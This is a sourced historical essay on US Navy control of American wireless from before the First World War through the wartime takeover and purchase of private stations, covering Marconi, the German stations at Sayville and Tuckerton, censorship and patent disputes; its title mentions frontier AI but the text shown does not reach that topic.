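# US Navy control of wireless in World War I, the founding of RCA, and what they suggest for frontier AI

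## Wireless in the United States before the war

General Electric, the electrical manufacturer, founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919 with the encouragement of US Navy officers. RCA took over the business of the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi), which a London company controlled and which had been the country's largest radio operator. The Navy had run almost all American radio since the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and the Secretary of the Navy wanted the Navy to keep control permanently. Congress would not agree, and a private American company replaced the public monopoly. The dispute over who should own radio had begun before the war, however, and most of its elements were already present in the summer of 1914.

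### Ships, navies and cables

Wireless in 1914 mostly meant Morse code, and most of the traffic went to or from ships. Low-powered coastal stations exchanged messages with passing vessels. Their standard range in the first decade was only 50 to 150 miles, according to Kruse (2002), *From Free Privilege to Regulation*. Passengers paid to send private telegrams, and shipowners came to see the equipment as a safety measure. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship in fog off Nantucket. Seawater shorted the *Republic*'s generators, but its operator reached a coastal station on battery power, and rescuers took about 1,650 people off the two ships. Six people were lost, according to Howeth (1963), *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*.

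Wireless appealed to navies because it let them give orders to ships beyond the horizon. The US Navy had sets in all its surface vessels by mid-1907, although Howeth, a retired Navy captain, concedes that the fleet was slow to use them.

Sending telegrams across an ocean by wireless was not yet much of a business. It required a high-power station, and in 1914 all but a few stations had a range of a few hundred miles at most. American Marconi had not established a reliable commercial service to Europe. Intercontinental telegrams therefore went by undersea cable, and most of the world's cables were British.

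*The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985) traces Britain's dominance of undersea cables to fairly mundane facts. British capital controlled the main sources of gutta-percha, the natural plastic that insulated the cables. The largest and most experienced cable manufacturer was British, and a single group of British companies held most of the privately owned network. In many places these companies also had exclusive landing rights, so competitors could not bring a cable ashore. Because they had laid the network to suit British trade and strategy, other countries' messages often passed through British relay points.

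Whoever controlled a relay point could read, delay, garble or lose a telegram. Even knowing that two firms were exchanging telegrams could be useful to a rival. This power might go unused for years in peacetime, but in a war the British navy could cut an enemy's cables. Wireless had no cables to cut, but anyone with a suitable receiver could overhear it, so codes were necessary. Germany recognized the value of wireless early, and in 1903 the Kaiser ordered two groups of German wireless firms to merge into one company, Telefunken, to counter Marconi.

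### Spark and continuous wave

A spark transmitter sends out radio waves in bursts. High voltage builds up across a gap until a spark jumps it. Current then surges back and forth in the antenna circuit and dies away as the energy radiates or turns to heat. Another spark starts the next burst. Aitken compares the antenna to a bell that a clapper strikes repeatedly. The operator makes dots and dashes by interrupting the train of sparks.

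A steady sine wave has one frequency, so it occupies one place on the radio spectrum. But Fourier analysis, the mathematical technique for splitting a complicated waveform into sine waves, shows that a fading burst like a spark transmitter's is the sum of many sine waves at different frequencies. The faster the burst fades, the wider the spread of frequencies. These components are physically real, and a sensitive enough receiver will pick them up, so a spark station interferes with its neighbors. It also wastes power on frequencies the intended receiver cannot use, which matters most over long distances.

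A continuous wave, steady and on one frequency, avoids both problems and can also carry speech. Many experimenters tried to send speech over a spark signal, but all failed because the spark was too noisy.

It was not obvious at the time that continuous waves would replace spark. Spark was familiar and improving every year, and in 1900 nobody had a continuous-wave transmitter of any useful power. By 1914 well-informed people had accepted the case for continuous waves, according to Aitken, but spark sets still far outnumbered the alternatives.

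### The arc, the alternator and the triode

There were three ways to make a continuous wave in 1914, and different companies had hold of each.

The Poulsen arc, a Danish invention that its inventor patented in 1903, uses an electric arc burning in a gas that contains hydrogen, with a resonant circuit connected across it. When the current through such an arc rises, the voltage across it falls, and this peculiarity feeds energy back into the circuit so that the oscillation keeps going. The engineer Cyril Elwell bought the American rights in 1909, by Howeth's account, and the Federal Telegraph Company of California developed the machine. Its big chance came at the Navy's new station at Arlington, Virginia, alongside a large spark set from the National Electric Signaling Company, the firm of the inventor Reginald Fessenden. FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*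 describes the result: the small, nearly silent arc reached Honolulu, and it held contact with outbound warships long after the spark signal had faded. The Navy ordered ten 30-kilowatt arcs for its ships on the spot, and in June 1913 a 100-kilowatt one for the Panama Canal Zone. (Reaching Honolulu in a test is not the same as running a service there. Howeth still gives Arlington a range of only about 1,000 miles in 1914.)

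The Alexanderson alternator is a more direct solution. It is a rotating generator that works on the same principle as those that supply household current, but its current alternates at radio frequencies. Ernst Alexanderson of General Electric designed the first ones for Fessenden, and General Electric kept the design. In 1914 the most powerful model delivered 2 kilowatts, but the company was building a 50-kilowatt machine, and Aitken sees no important obstacle to still larger ones. German and French engineers had their own alternators. The Marconi companies had none, and the question of whether to sell them General Electric's machine led to the negotiations of 1919.

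The triode was the newest device and later became almost universal. Lee de Forest made it in 1906 by placing a wire grid between the two elements of an earlier vacuum tube. A hot filament gives off electrons, which cross to a metal plate. A small change in the grid's voltage produces a large change in the current reaching the plate, so the tube amplifies. If some of the output is fed back to the grid, the tube oscillates and generates a continuous wave. Tube transmitters were barely out of the laboratory in 1914, but the triode was already useful in receivers. Mixing the incoming signal with a weak local oscillation of slightly different frequency produces an audible beat, and the triode was the first satisfactory source of that oscillation.

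The telephone company AT&T bought the rights to Lee de Forest's audion, an early vacuum tube, in three stages. In July 1913 it paid $50,000 for every use except wireless, through an attorney who did not reveal his client. De Forest had asked for $100,000, and Aitken cites evidence that AT&T would have paid it, but de Forest was desperate for money and facing a fraud trial. AT&T paid another $90,000 in August 1914 for a nonexclusive license in wireless telephony, and $250,000 in 1917 for nearly all the remaining rights.

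Even so, it could not lawfully make a triode. American Marconi held the patent on British physicist Ambrose Fleming's two-element tube, and in a suit that began in 1915, a court found that the triode infringed it. American Marconi admitted infringing de Forest's patents, so neither side could make triodes without the other's permission. Edwin Armstrong also disputed de Forest's claim to the feedback circuit, and General Electric and AT&T each claimed the high-vacuum version of the tube.

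### American Marconi

American Marconi, the company with the most stations, controlled neither the arc nor the alternator. It relied on spark transmitters, as did its parent, Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company of London (British Marconi). British Marconi owned at least 57 percent of American Marconi's stock in 1905, by Kruse's figures, and made its strategic decisions. British Marconi acquired rights to the Poulsen arc in 1914 but did not use them.

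The Marconi companies had a network of stations, and they protected it. Until 1906 they leased equipment but would not sell it. Their shore stations also refused messages from ships that carried another maker's set, so a shipowner who bought elsewhere could reach few stations. The policy caused a diplomatic incident in 1902. Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, tried to send Theodore Roosevelt a message of thanks while sailing home from an American visit, but the Marconi station at Nantucket refused it because his liner had German apparatus.

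American Marconi's lawyers defended the practice to Roosevelt in 1904 by saying that stations of different design could not work together efficiently. This looks like a pretext, because the Navy had run tests around New York with mixed equipment and, according to Howeth, had no difficulty.

An international conference in Berlin in 1906 made it compulsory for different makes of wireless to exchange messages, but the US Senate, under pressure from the wireless companies, did not ratify the agreement until April 1912. The Wireless Ship Act of 1910 had already required large passenger ships to carry wireless. Kruse reads the Act as also requiring their sets to exchange messages with other makes, but Howeth says it did not. By the end of 1912 the obligation was beyond dispute.

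By then American Marconi had much less competition to exclude. Its main rival, United Wireless, had grown out of de Forest's early companies and was funded largely by selling stock to the public on wild promises. Its president went to prison for fraud. In 1912 the company lost a patent suit to Marconi and went bankrupt, and British Marconi bought the assets and transferred them to its American subsidiary. United Wireless seems to have built most of the network that made American Marconi a near monopoly. Howeth dismisses the assets as a few leftovers, but by Kruse's figures the trustees received between $650,000 and $750,000, and American Marconi had five land stations in 1909 and 62 shore stations in the Navy's 1913 list.

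A few other wireless companies remained. Federal Telegraph ran a fairly reliable night service between San Francisco and Hawaii, and a subsidiary of the United Fruit Company linked Boston and New Orleans with Central America.

### The Radio Act of 1912

Until late 1912, anyone in the United States could operate a transmitter at any power and on any wavelength. Commercial, naval and amateur operators interfered with one another's signals, sometimes on purpose. Wireless companies fought regulation for most of a decade, arguing that it would freeze a young technology and destroy the value of their patents.

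The Radio Act changed this in August 1912. A Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill before the *Titanic* sank that April, although the disaster is often credited with the change and probably helped with the timing. The act required a federal license for every private transmitting station and operator, gave distress calls priority, and let military stations claim the first quarter of each hour where their traffic clashed with private traffic. Naval stations could handle commercial messages for a fee where no commercial station lay within 100 miles.

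Every license included the condition that would matter most in 1917. The President could, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", close any station and remove its apparatus, or authorize any government department, not only the Navy, to use or control it, "upon just compensation to the owners". The power therefore extended to peacetime emergencies.

Amateurs, many of them teenagers with homemade spark sets, had to stay at wavelengths of 200 meters or less (frequencies of 1,500 kilohertz and up), where their range was short. The amateurs' champion Hugo Gernsback had supported the 200-meter rule, and the government gave selected amateurs special licenses for longer waves. For these reasons White, in *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, finds the later story that officials had meant to kill the hobby melodramatic. The hobby kept growing, and amateurs had become a political force by the time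 the Navy asked Congress for a monopoly.

### The Navy's claim

The Navy distrusted Marconi from the start. It rejected the company's first terms as monopolistic, then spent two years watching the market, according to Howeth. By 1904 it had 20 shore stations and wanted at least 60 more, but it kept coming into conflict with other parts of the government. At San Francisco, the Army refused to give up one good site, and the Weather Bureau, then part of the Department of Agriculture, already occupied another.

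In June 1904 Roosevelt appointed a board of five, three of them naval officers, to settle the matter. The board reported unanimously on July 12, and Roosevelt approved its recommendations on July 29. The Navy would run the government's coastal radio system. The Army could build stations where they did not interfere. Supervision of private stations, which needed legislation, would go to the civilian Department of Commerce and Labor.

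The Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, had told Roosevelt that so useful an industry should not be "controlled directly by a military branch of the Government". Yet Aitken finds that the Navy treated the 1904 report, which Congress never endorsed, as a mandate to supervise American radio in general, and that the 1912 Act did little to change that view. Josephus Daniels, Woodrow Wilson's secretary of the navy, believed that the government should own radio outright, just as it ran the mails.

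Germany had built up Telefunken as a rival to Marconi, but on Aitken's account the US Navy did close to the opposite with American companies. Its coastal stations carried ships' messages for free, which took business from private operators, and it spread its orders over so many small suppliers that hardly any grew strong. It also bought copies of Fessenden's patented receiver from de Forest's company, and Kruse notes that it encouraged the company to keep supplying them even after a court had ruled for Fessenden. Aitken thinks steadier buying and more respect for patents might have saved Fessenden's firm. Kruse is less sure, because Fessenden was so bad at business. The main exception to this pattern was Federal Telegraph, but the Navy began buying from it only after 1912, and in 1914 no American company could seriously compete with Marconi.

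## The German-owned stations at Tuckerton and Sayville, 1914–1917

When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, German companies had two high-power stations on the American coast. The one at Sayville, on Long Island, had opened in 1912 and exchanged messages with Nauen, near Berlin. The other, at Tuckerton, New Jersey, was nearly new, and its partner station was at Eilvese, near Hanover. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables within days. In *Keeping the Stars and Stripes in the Ether*, Commander Stanford Hooper, head of the Navy's radio division after the war, calls the link between Sayville and Nauen the only fast channel that Germany and its allies still had to the outside world.

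These stations could make it hard for the United States to stay neutral, because a transmitter powerful enough to reach Berlin could also reach German warships in the Atlantic.

### The order of August 5 and the censors

President Wilson's first step was his executive order of August 5, printed in full in The Wireless Age's *Wilson's Proclamation* (1914). It prohibited all radio stations under American jurisdiction from handling messages "of an unneutral nature" or doing any belligerent an unneutral service, but did not define "unneutral." Although the Department of Commerce licensed stations, the order gave enforcement to Navy Secretary Daniels, who could take whatever action he thought necessary.

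Daniels put naval officers into the stations as censors. They could not pass messages in code or cipher to or from a belligerent's ships or shore stations, except for American officials. The ban also covered code sent to a belligerent through a foreign station. A plain-language message was also unneutral if it was about a belligerent's military operations, equipment or personnel. A censor could insist on seeing a message in a language he understood. If he was still in doubt, he had to stop it and telegraph Washington.

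The Navy applied the order widely. Howeth writes that it temporarily silenced every amateur in one naval district to impress on them the need to transmit as little as possible, and that customs officials sealed the radio sets of belligerent ships in American waters.

It is unclear how well the censors did at first. A naval censor was already at Sayville, but *Wireless Violation Charged*, a newspaper report from Ottawa dated August 14, describes a Canadian complaint that a military station there had picked up German code going from Sayville to Cartagena, Colombia. The Canadian government believed the messages then went to Berlin by way of islands in the Pacific.

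### Why the cables escaped

The ban on code applied to both sides but hurt only Germany, because Britain could still send code to America by cable. Hooper says the British government had even forbidden British Marconi to exchange traffic with American Marconi's high-power stations because the cables were adequate. The Public's *The U.S. and the European War* (1914) reports that on August 8 the German-American Chamber of Commerce in New York protested to Wilson that the English and French cables were running without any censorship and carrying news of German ships' movements.

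The State Department gave two reasons for the difference, in a January 1916 letter to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. QST's *Wireless Censorship* (1917) reprints the main passage. One reason was that belligerents could cut cables themselves but could not interrupt wireless, so stopping cable traffic was up to them. Britain had cut a German cable near the Azores, and a German naval force had cut a British one near Fanning Island in the Pacific.

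The letter gave more weight to the other reason, that warships at sea can receive wireless messages directly but cannot receive cables. If a station on American soil sent a cruiser the location of an enemy merchant ship, American territory would become a base for naval operations. Every ship within range could also receive a message sent to Berlin, so the censors had to check all cipher traffic, whatever its address.

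This second argument is better, but it leaves much of the German complaint unanswered. Someone in New York could cable a German ship's position to London, and a British station could then radio it to a cruiser.

The British censored the cables. The telegram *The Consul General at Stockholm (Harris) to the Secretary of State* reports that English censors made it almost impossible for Swedish businessmen to trade. Sweden had arranged to send messages to America through Nauen and Sayville instead.

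Germany also had to answer a legal objection, because the Hague convention of 1907 forbade belligerents to put up wireless stations on neutral territory to communicate with their forces. In *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, Gerard (1914), the American ambassador in Berlin, summarizes the German reply: private companies had built both stations for public use, Britain had not ratified the convention, and the German government had no connection with either station, "directly or indirectly." The last claim is doubtful, because Telefunken owned part of the company at Sayville and the Kaiser had ordered the merger that created Telefunken.

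### Code books and the takeover of Tuckerton

Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan looked for a way to let Germany use code without letting it direct warships. On August 21 he proposed interim terms that would let Sayville send cipher if an American official saw the contents in confidence (Bryan, 1914, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)*). By September 3 he had a general version that let all belligerents use code and cipher by wireless if they gave the American censors copies of their code books, according to The Wireless Age's *The Censorship Situation* (1914). The censors would keep the books and the messages secret from everyone outside the US government.

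Two days later, on September 5, Wilson went beyond censorship with Executive Order 2042, which provided for the government to take over one or more stations whose signals could cross the Atlantic. According to the summary in the Monthly Catalog's *Radiotelegraphy*, the government would use or control them to communicate with land stations in Europe, as a means of enforcing the August order. The Navy took over Tuckerton. On September 22 the State Department sent the regulations for the station to foreign diplomats. Its covering note, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Representatives of Foreign Governments* (1914), said that only American citizens would operate the station.

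Howeth describes how the Navy ran Tuckerton. The station communicated only with shore stations, and official messages went ahead of commercial and press traffic. The Navy accepted coded messages only if it could decode them, and foreign-language messages only with a translation. A censor had to countersign every message before it was sent or delivered. Customers paid 25 cents a word, and the Navy took no responsibility for delivery.

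Tuckerton exchanged traffic only with Eilvese, although in principle it was open to any station in Europe, including British ones. The US Navy was therefore operating one end of a German telegraph service. From January 1915, Washington let the censors at other stations treat ordinary business and personal messages more leniently, because they could require all questionable ones to go through Tuckerton.

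It was uncertain who owned the Tuckerton station, which made its revenue awkward to handle. The German note to Gerard named the owner as Homag, the German company that also owned Eilvese, but Hooper says the builders were ostensibly putting up Tuckerton for a French concern. The Navy let Homag maintain the equipment, reimbursed its certified expenses, and held the rest of the revenue in trust until the ownership could be settled. Between October 27, 1914, and June 30, 1915, the station sent 13,789 paid messages, about 56 a day, and its net income was $38,929.47, or roughly $2.80 a message.

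### American Marconi's challenge

Every operating company except American Marconi accepted the Navy's conditions, according to Howeth. American Marconi's president, John Griggs, a former US attorney general, telegraphed Daniels on August 12 to ask what law allowed the Navy to censor his company's messages. Daniels offered to take up the question with the current attorney general. Griggs declined and a week later sent a legal brief instead.

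The brief, which appears in The Wireless Age's *The Censorship of Messages* (1914), argued that no statute or rule of international law stopped a private company from carrying messages for a belligerent. Americans could lawfully sell arms to the countries at war, and railroads and cable companies served that trade. Congress had recently passed laws on wireless and could have added a ban, but had not. Griggs also argued that even if certain messages were illegal, the government could prosecute the sender afterwards but could not install a censor beforehand. He argued that the same reasoning would allow a censor in every newspaper office to stop libels before they were printed. He also objected that a censor who decided what was lawful was acting as a court whose decisions could not be appealed.

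On September 2, the British cruiser *Suffolk* sent a message to the company's coastal station at Siasconset, on Nantucket, for a private individual in New York. It asked him to be off Sandy Hook at eleven the next morning with supplies and newspapers. The station forwarded the message without consulting the censor, who sent a copy to Washington. The Navy called this an unneutral act and threatened to close the station unless the company could explain itself.

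Griggs replied on September 9 that the international wireless conventions obliged a licensed station to forward such a message. He said that only the Department of Commerce had authority over the company, and that the censor had himself broken the secrecy clause of the Radio Act of 1912 by copying the message to Washington. He added that closing Siasconset would do more harm to ships in distress than to American Marconi. He did not address the condition in every station license that let the President close a station in time of "public peril."

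Attorney General Thomas Gregory disagreed with Griggs, who had argued that the Navy could not act because no statute allowed it to. In an opinion quoted in Justia's *The President as Executor of the Law of Nations*, Gregory advised that the President could "close down, or take charge of and operate, the plant" through the Navy or any other suitable department if he thought this necessary to enforce neutrality. Gregory reasoned that the President had a duty to protect the country's foreign relations and could choose the means "in the absence of any statutory restrictions."

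The Navy ordered Siasconset closed on September 24. The closure did little practical damage because the company moved two operators to its station at South Wellfleet, on Cape Cod, which took over Siasconset's business.

American Marconi asked a federal court to stop the Navy from interfering with its stations. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and the company did not appeal, so no court decided whether Griggs or Gregory was right. Howeth puts the dismissal before the closure, which looks like a mistake, because *Marconi Station Closed by U. S.*, a news report from the time, describes the company as only threatening to sue when the station shut down. Siasconset reopened on January 16, 1915, after the company agreed to follow the Navy's regulations, according to White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*.

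Howeth writes that no commercial company violated neutrality after the *Suffolk* affair, but the government thought otherwise at least once. In October 1914 it ordered American Marconi's Honolulu station to close for sending a message that revealed that the German gunship *Geier* was there. It soon withdrew the order, as OneTubeRadio's *U.S. Orders Closing of Honolulu Marconi Station, 1914* (2014) recounts.

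### The takeover of Sayville

Sayville stayed in German hands, with a censor, for nearly a year after the Navy took over Tuckerton. Reception was poor in summer, when static was worst, and in 1915 the station's owner, the Atlantic Communication Company, raised its power from 35 to 100 kilowatts and put up 500-foot towers. In June the British Embassy complained to the State Department that the machinery was entirely German and had come through Holland since the war began. It added that the experts overseeing the work included Jonathan Zenneck, a physicist who had recently served in the German army.

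The new equipment needed a new license, and the Secretary of Commerce refused it. His reasons appear in The Wireless Age's *The Quenching of Sayville*: the station was under German ownership, had German apparatus, and communicated with stations that the German government controlled. To license such a station after the war had begun would itself be an unneutral act. The Navy took over on July 9, 1915, by Howeth's date. (Other accounts give July 7 or 8, and a State Department footnote says early August, which is probably an error.)

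Naval operators then ran Sayville under the same rules as Tuckerton, but because nobody disputed its ownership, the revenue went to the Atlantic Communication Company. The company kept the accounts and sent the Navy copies of every message and form for checking. Censors could also alter messages. The Appendix's *The Invention of Wireless Cryptography* quotes a 1916 magazine account in which an officer returns suspicious messages or rewords them to destroy any code that depends on the exact wording.

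### The Apgar recordings

Ten days after the takeover, the New York *World* published a more dramatic explanation for it. The Secret Service had been investigating Sayville with the help of Charles Apgar, an amateur in Westfield, New Jersey, who had found a way to record wireless signals on wax phonograph cylinders.

Apgar recorded the station's traffic 14 nights in a row, usually from eleven until about two. Each morning he transcribed the signals and sent the text to William Flynn, the head of the Secret Service. A censor at Sayville saw the text the company submitted but had no record of what the transmitter then sent. Apgar's transcripts let officials compare the two.

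The censors had already rejected some commercial messages as implausible, such as American orders for cotton from Germany, which was cut off from trade. Some people feared that messages like these carried information for submarines. Karl Frank, who managed Sayville, said this was physically impossible because the station's waves were 8,000 to 10,000 meters long and submarine sets used much shorter ones. But wireless experts pointed out that Nauen could repeat a message on another wavelength. Frank also said it was physically impossible to record wireless on a cylinder, but Apgar had already demonstrated it to the chief radio inspector for the port of New York.

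The recordings proved that someone could check a station's output independently, but it is much less clear that they proved Sayville had broken the rules. The *World* wrote only of a "definite probability" of unneutral use, and officials kept the details secret. *The Appendix* states as fact that small additions to innocent messages hid instructions for submarines, but it does not reproduce any such instruction, and some of the methods it describes were magazine speculation. Rumors also circulated that Sayville had helped sink the *Lusitania*, but *The Appendix* places these among speculation and conspiracy theories.

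Dominion's *Sayville Wireless* (1915), a newspaper report from the week of the takeover, carried two more specific charges against the German ambassador, Count Bernstorff. The first was that he had hidden figures with secret meanings in requests for repeats, which the station had not reported to the government. Apgar's method could catch that. The second was that he had given the censors a false translation of his code. Recording the messages or having naval operators send them would not help with this, because the transmitted message would match the approved text exactly.

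It is also doubtful that the recordings caused the takeover. The Henry Ford museum's catalog entry *Homemade Audion Control Box, Used by Charles Apgar, 1915* says that they convinced the government to seize the station. Some New York newspapers objected at the time that the cylinders had not reached Washington until after the seizure. Apgar answered that the Secret Service had received his transcripts within hours of each night's transmissions. Officials could therefore have used the transcripts in time, but his answer does not show that they did. The Secretary of Commerce's published reasons were about German ownership and equipment, and they would have applied even if every message from Sayville had been innocent.

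## The Navy takes over and buys the private stations, 1917–1918

Congress declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The same day, Wilson issued *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), which directed the government to take over the private radio stations it needed for naval communications, "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and allowed it to close the rest. The Radio Act of 1912 gave the President this power in wartime, so this time nobody had to argue about what neutrality allowed. Wilson again left enforcement to Daniels.

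In mid-April Daniels suspended the license of every shore station the government was not operating and told the owners to dismantle their equipment or lose it. Wilson's order had mentioned closing stations but not removing their apparatus, as McGeehan and Wahl point out in *To Rule the (Air)Waves*, and on April 30 he issued a second order, No. 2605A, that also covered removal. The 1912 Act had already allowed apparatus to be removed. The two orders were otherwise nearly identical. According to an editor's note in *Executive Order Assuming Control of Radio Communication* (1918), the second added nine words to the end of one paragraph and cited the Constitution and the declaration of war.

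On April 28 Wilson had also put the Navy in charge of censoring the submarine cables and the Army in charge of censoring telegraph and telephone lines. American censors could now read the cable traffic they had been missing since 1914.

### How many stations

Captain Samuel Bryant, the acting head of the Navy's communication service, gave the official count in *The United States Naval Communication Service* (1919). The Navy had 55 stations of its own in January 1917. It took over and operated 59 commercial stations and built 67 more. Bryant mentions only "several" private stations that the Navy closed, besides the amateur stations, which all had to shut down.

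The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) gives different numbers. It reports that the Navy's purchases in 1918 raised its stations from 58 to 111 and left 16 commercial shore stations in other hands, which makes 53 purchased stations and 69 commercial stations in all. The two counts agree if the Navy operated 59 of the 69 and closed the other ten, and "several" could well mean ten.

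Other discrepancies are harder to explain. Most of Bryant's 67 new stations are missing from the Herald's 58, perhaps because the newspaper left out special-purpose stations such as those that took bearings on ships. The Navy's 1913 list showed 62 shore stations for American Marconi alone. Either the company had closed some by 1917 or the lists used different definitions.

Only a few of these stations could transmit across an ocean. The Navy's own engineering history, *Radio Telegraphy*, names eight private high-power stations that the Navy seized: three Federal Telegraph stations on the Pacific circuit; American Marconi's stations at Bolinas in California, Kahuku in Hawaii and New Brunswick in New Jersey; and the German-built stations at Sayville and Tuckerton, which the Navy was already running.

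The Navy also had copies of the messages that Sayville and Tuckerton had exchanged with Germany before the war. It went through them with the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy-owned assets. One message led to the seizure of German-owned ships worth $10 million, according to the New York Herald. The Navy invested the stations' receipts from the neutrality period in Liberty bonds, the government's war loan, over the protest of the German agent, who was by then in an internment camp.

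The Navy Department's traffic grew from about 125,000 dispatches in the year before the war to about a million between April 1918 and April 1919, by Bryant's figures. Merchant ships kept radio silence except in emergencies, because submarines might trace their signals. They listened at fixed hours for orders from shore stations. The Navy still carried commercial messages, and Daniels reported paying $74,852.59 from this business into the Treasury in 1917, according to McGeehan and Wahl.

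### Contracts without bidding

The Navy needed more than 10,000 radio sets, and the Army had to equip about two million men. Hooper and General George Squier, the Army's chief signal officer, divided up the manufacturers to keep the two services from bidding against each other, according to Howeth's *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* (1963). The Army had priority at General Electric and at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, and the Navy at the many small radio firms. Both of the Army's companies also supplied the Navy, though, and at least one of the Navy's firms made sets for the Army.

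Hooper then abandoned competitive bidding. His division decided which firm was best equipped to make each item and, where it could, assigned it to at least two. The head of the Navy's purchasing bureau doubted he had the authority to approve this, so he took Hooper and the list of assignments to Franklin D. Roosevelt, the assistant secretary of the navy, who initialed it.

The firms had two days to quote prices, and those with reasonable quotes received contracts. If a firm seemed to be profiteering, the Navy ordered it to make the equipment at cost plus 10 percent. This capped the firm's margin but let it earn more by spending more. American Marconi received an extra 10 percent to pay for enlarging its factory at Aldene, New Jersey.

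When only one firm made an item, the Navy directed it to give a second firm the information needed to produce it. A few firms objected, but Howeth writes that the "mere suggestion" of a government takeover of their plants was enough to change their minds. The Navy also threatened to cancel the contracts of several firms that tried to hire radio engineers away from other firms.

*Radio Telegraphy* gives a more favorable account, in which the manufacturers carried out every request willingly. It also claims that no ship was ever late for lack of a radio. Howeth repeats this claim, but the Navy is its only source.

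### Protection from patent suits

A second manufacturer was no use to the Navy if a patent owner could stop its production. In 1917 almost any good radio set infringed somebody's patent. Lieutenant Commander Edwin Loftin, who later reviewed the claims, said that none of the Navy's suppliers owned enough basic patents to lawfully build a complete transmitter or receiver. The triode was the worst case, because American Marconi and de Forest could each block the other from making it.

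A law of June 1910 let patent owners seek reasonable compensation in the Court of Claims when the government used an invention without a license. In September 1915, American Marconi sought an injunction against a manufacturer, Emil Simon, who was supplying the Navy with sets that the company said infringed its tuning patent. Simon answered that the company's only remedy was against the government, and two federal courts agreed. Manufacturers took this as permission to build whatever the Navy designed (Howeth 1963, *The Navy and the Patent Situation*).

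On March 4, 1918, the Supreme Court reversed the decision and held the manufacturers liable. Many firms had by then been infringing patents for years at the Navy's request, and they threatened to stop production. On March 29 Roosevelt, as acting secretary, told the De Forest company in what became known as the "Farragut letter" that the government would take on certain responsibilities for patent claims. He was prepared to write to other firms as well. Congress settled the matter on July 1 with a law under which the owner of any patented invention "used or manufactured by or for the United States" could sue only the government, and only for money.

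A firm with a Navy order could therefore put Marconi's tuning, de Forest's triode and Armstrong's feedback circuit into one receiver without the patent owners' permission. The owners could instead claim compensation from the Treasury. The arrangement applied only to government orders, so a manufacturer who wanted to sell the same receiver to the public after the war would again need the owners' permission.

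The government set up an Interdepartmental Radio Board to work out what it owed. The board reviewed 1,400 contracts from July 1910 to January 1920 for apparatus that had cost $40.4 million. Ninety percent of the equipment dated from after 1916, and much of it was still in crates. Seven firms claimed a total of $14.86 million, and 17 other claimants named no figure.

In May 1921 the board recommended paying the claimants a total of $2.87 million, about 7 percent of what the apparatus had cost. The largest share, $1.25 million, was for American Marconi, which had at first listed 350 patents but cut the list to four once it understood how the board judged claims. Howeth calls the board fair and impartial, but its chairman was Loftin, and Hooper, who had ordered much of the equipment, was also a member. Congress declined to appropriate the money and left the claimants to go to the Court of Claims,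 where the government eventually settled nearly all the cases.

### The alternator at New Brunswick

General Electric had spent years working on the Alexanderson alternator but had been unable to test it in a working station. In January 1917 it agreed with American Marconi to install a 50-kilowatt machine at New Brunswick at its own expense. The machine was ready by the end of March. The Navy took over the station about a week later, and tests began in May.

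The Navy wanted transatlantic radio mainly in case German submarines cut the cables. When Allied officers met in October 1917 to plan a substitute, they could use three European stations, but only Lyons could communicate satisfactorily with the United States, Bryant says. The other two were in Rome and Carnarvon, Wales. The officers decided that the European stations would transmit during certain hours and the American ones during the rest. Messages for Europe went from Washington over leased wires to Belmar, New Jersey, which forwarded them by radio, according to InfoAge's *The Naval Period*. In July 1918 the Navy moved control of the transmitters from Belmar to Washington.

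Despite its lower power, the 50-kilowatt alternator at New Brunswick gave better service across the Atlantic than the 100-kilowatt arc at Arlington or the 350-kilowatt spark transmitter that Marconi had originally installed at New Brunswick. It held its frequency more steadily than an arc, and operators could send faster with it. An arc also had to keep burning between dots and dashes, so it radiated an unwanted second wave, which the alternator avoided. The alternator was not the only reason for the better service, because Alexanderson had also improved the antenna and the speed control.

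Twice in March 1918 the drive belt slipped off the oil pump and the machine stopped, so Alexanderson drove the pump directly from the main shaft in the next model. Hooper called the 50-kilowatt machine "a boy doing a man's job" because he thought it was too small for transatlantic service.

During the winter of 1917–18, storms brought down the antennas at Sayville and Arlington, and Tuckerton's German alternator burned out. For a time New Brunswick carried almost all transatlantic radio traffic. *Radio Telegraphy* instead describes Tuckerton as the main station for this traffic until July 1918. Both accounts may be right about different months, since the Navy fitted Tuckerton with a 100-kilowatt arc transmitter.

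In September 1918 a 200-kilowatt alternator went into service at New Brunswick, and until February 1920 it handled most of the radio traffic with Europe. *Radio Telegraphy* calls New Brunswick the best station the Navy operated during the war. The Navy also kept building stations with arcs. In September 1918 it opened one at Annapolis with an arc of about 500 kilowatts, and it was building another near Bordeaux with two arcs of 1,000 kilowatts each. By the Armistice in November the American stations could together send several thousand words an hour.

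Nobody had settled who would keep the alternators. American Marconi owned the New Brunswick station, the Navy ran it, and General Electric owned both alternators and had not been paid for either. Hooper was determined that the alternators should never belong to a company that was not "100 percent American."

### Buying Federal Telegraph

The April orders let the Navy use private stations during the war but not keep them afterwards. Daniels had wanted the government to buy most of them as well as operate them. He recommended this in a letter he drafted a week before the declaration of war, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (Daniels, 1917), but then wrote "Do not send" at the top. In a draft statement for Congress from the same day, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (Daniels, 1917), he argued that power to take over stations when war broke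 out "is not sufficient."

Wilson eventually approved March 1, 1920, as the date for returning the stations to their owners (Howeth 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). By then the Navy had bought most of the stations.

The Navy began its purchases with Federal Telegraph, the company that made its arc transmitters. In 1917 Federal had agreed to join the two Marconi companies in a venture to serve South America. Federal would hold a quarter of the shares, and each Marconi company three-eighths. The Navy and the State Department objected to British control. They withdrew the objection when Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, assured them verbally that nobody would vote the British-held stock in his company, but the venture never operated.

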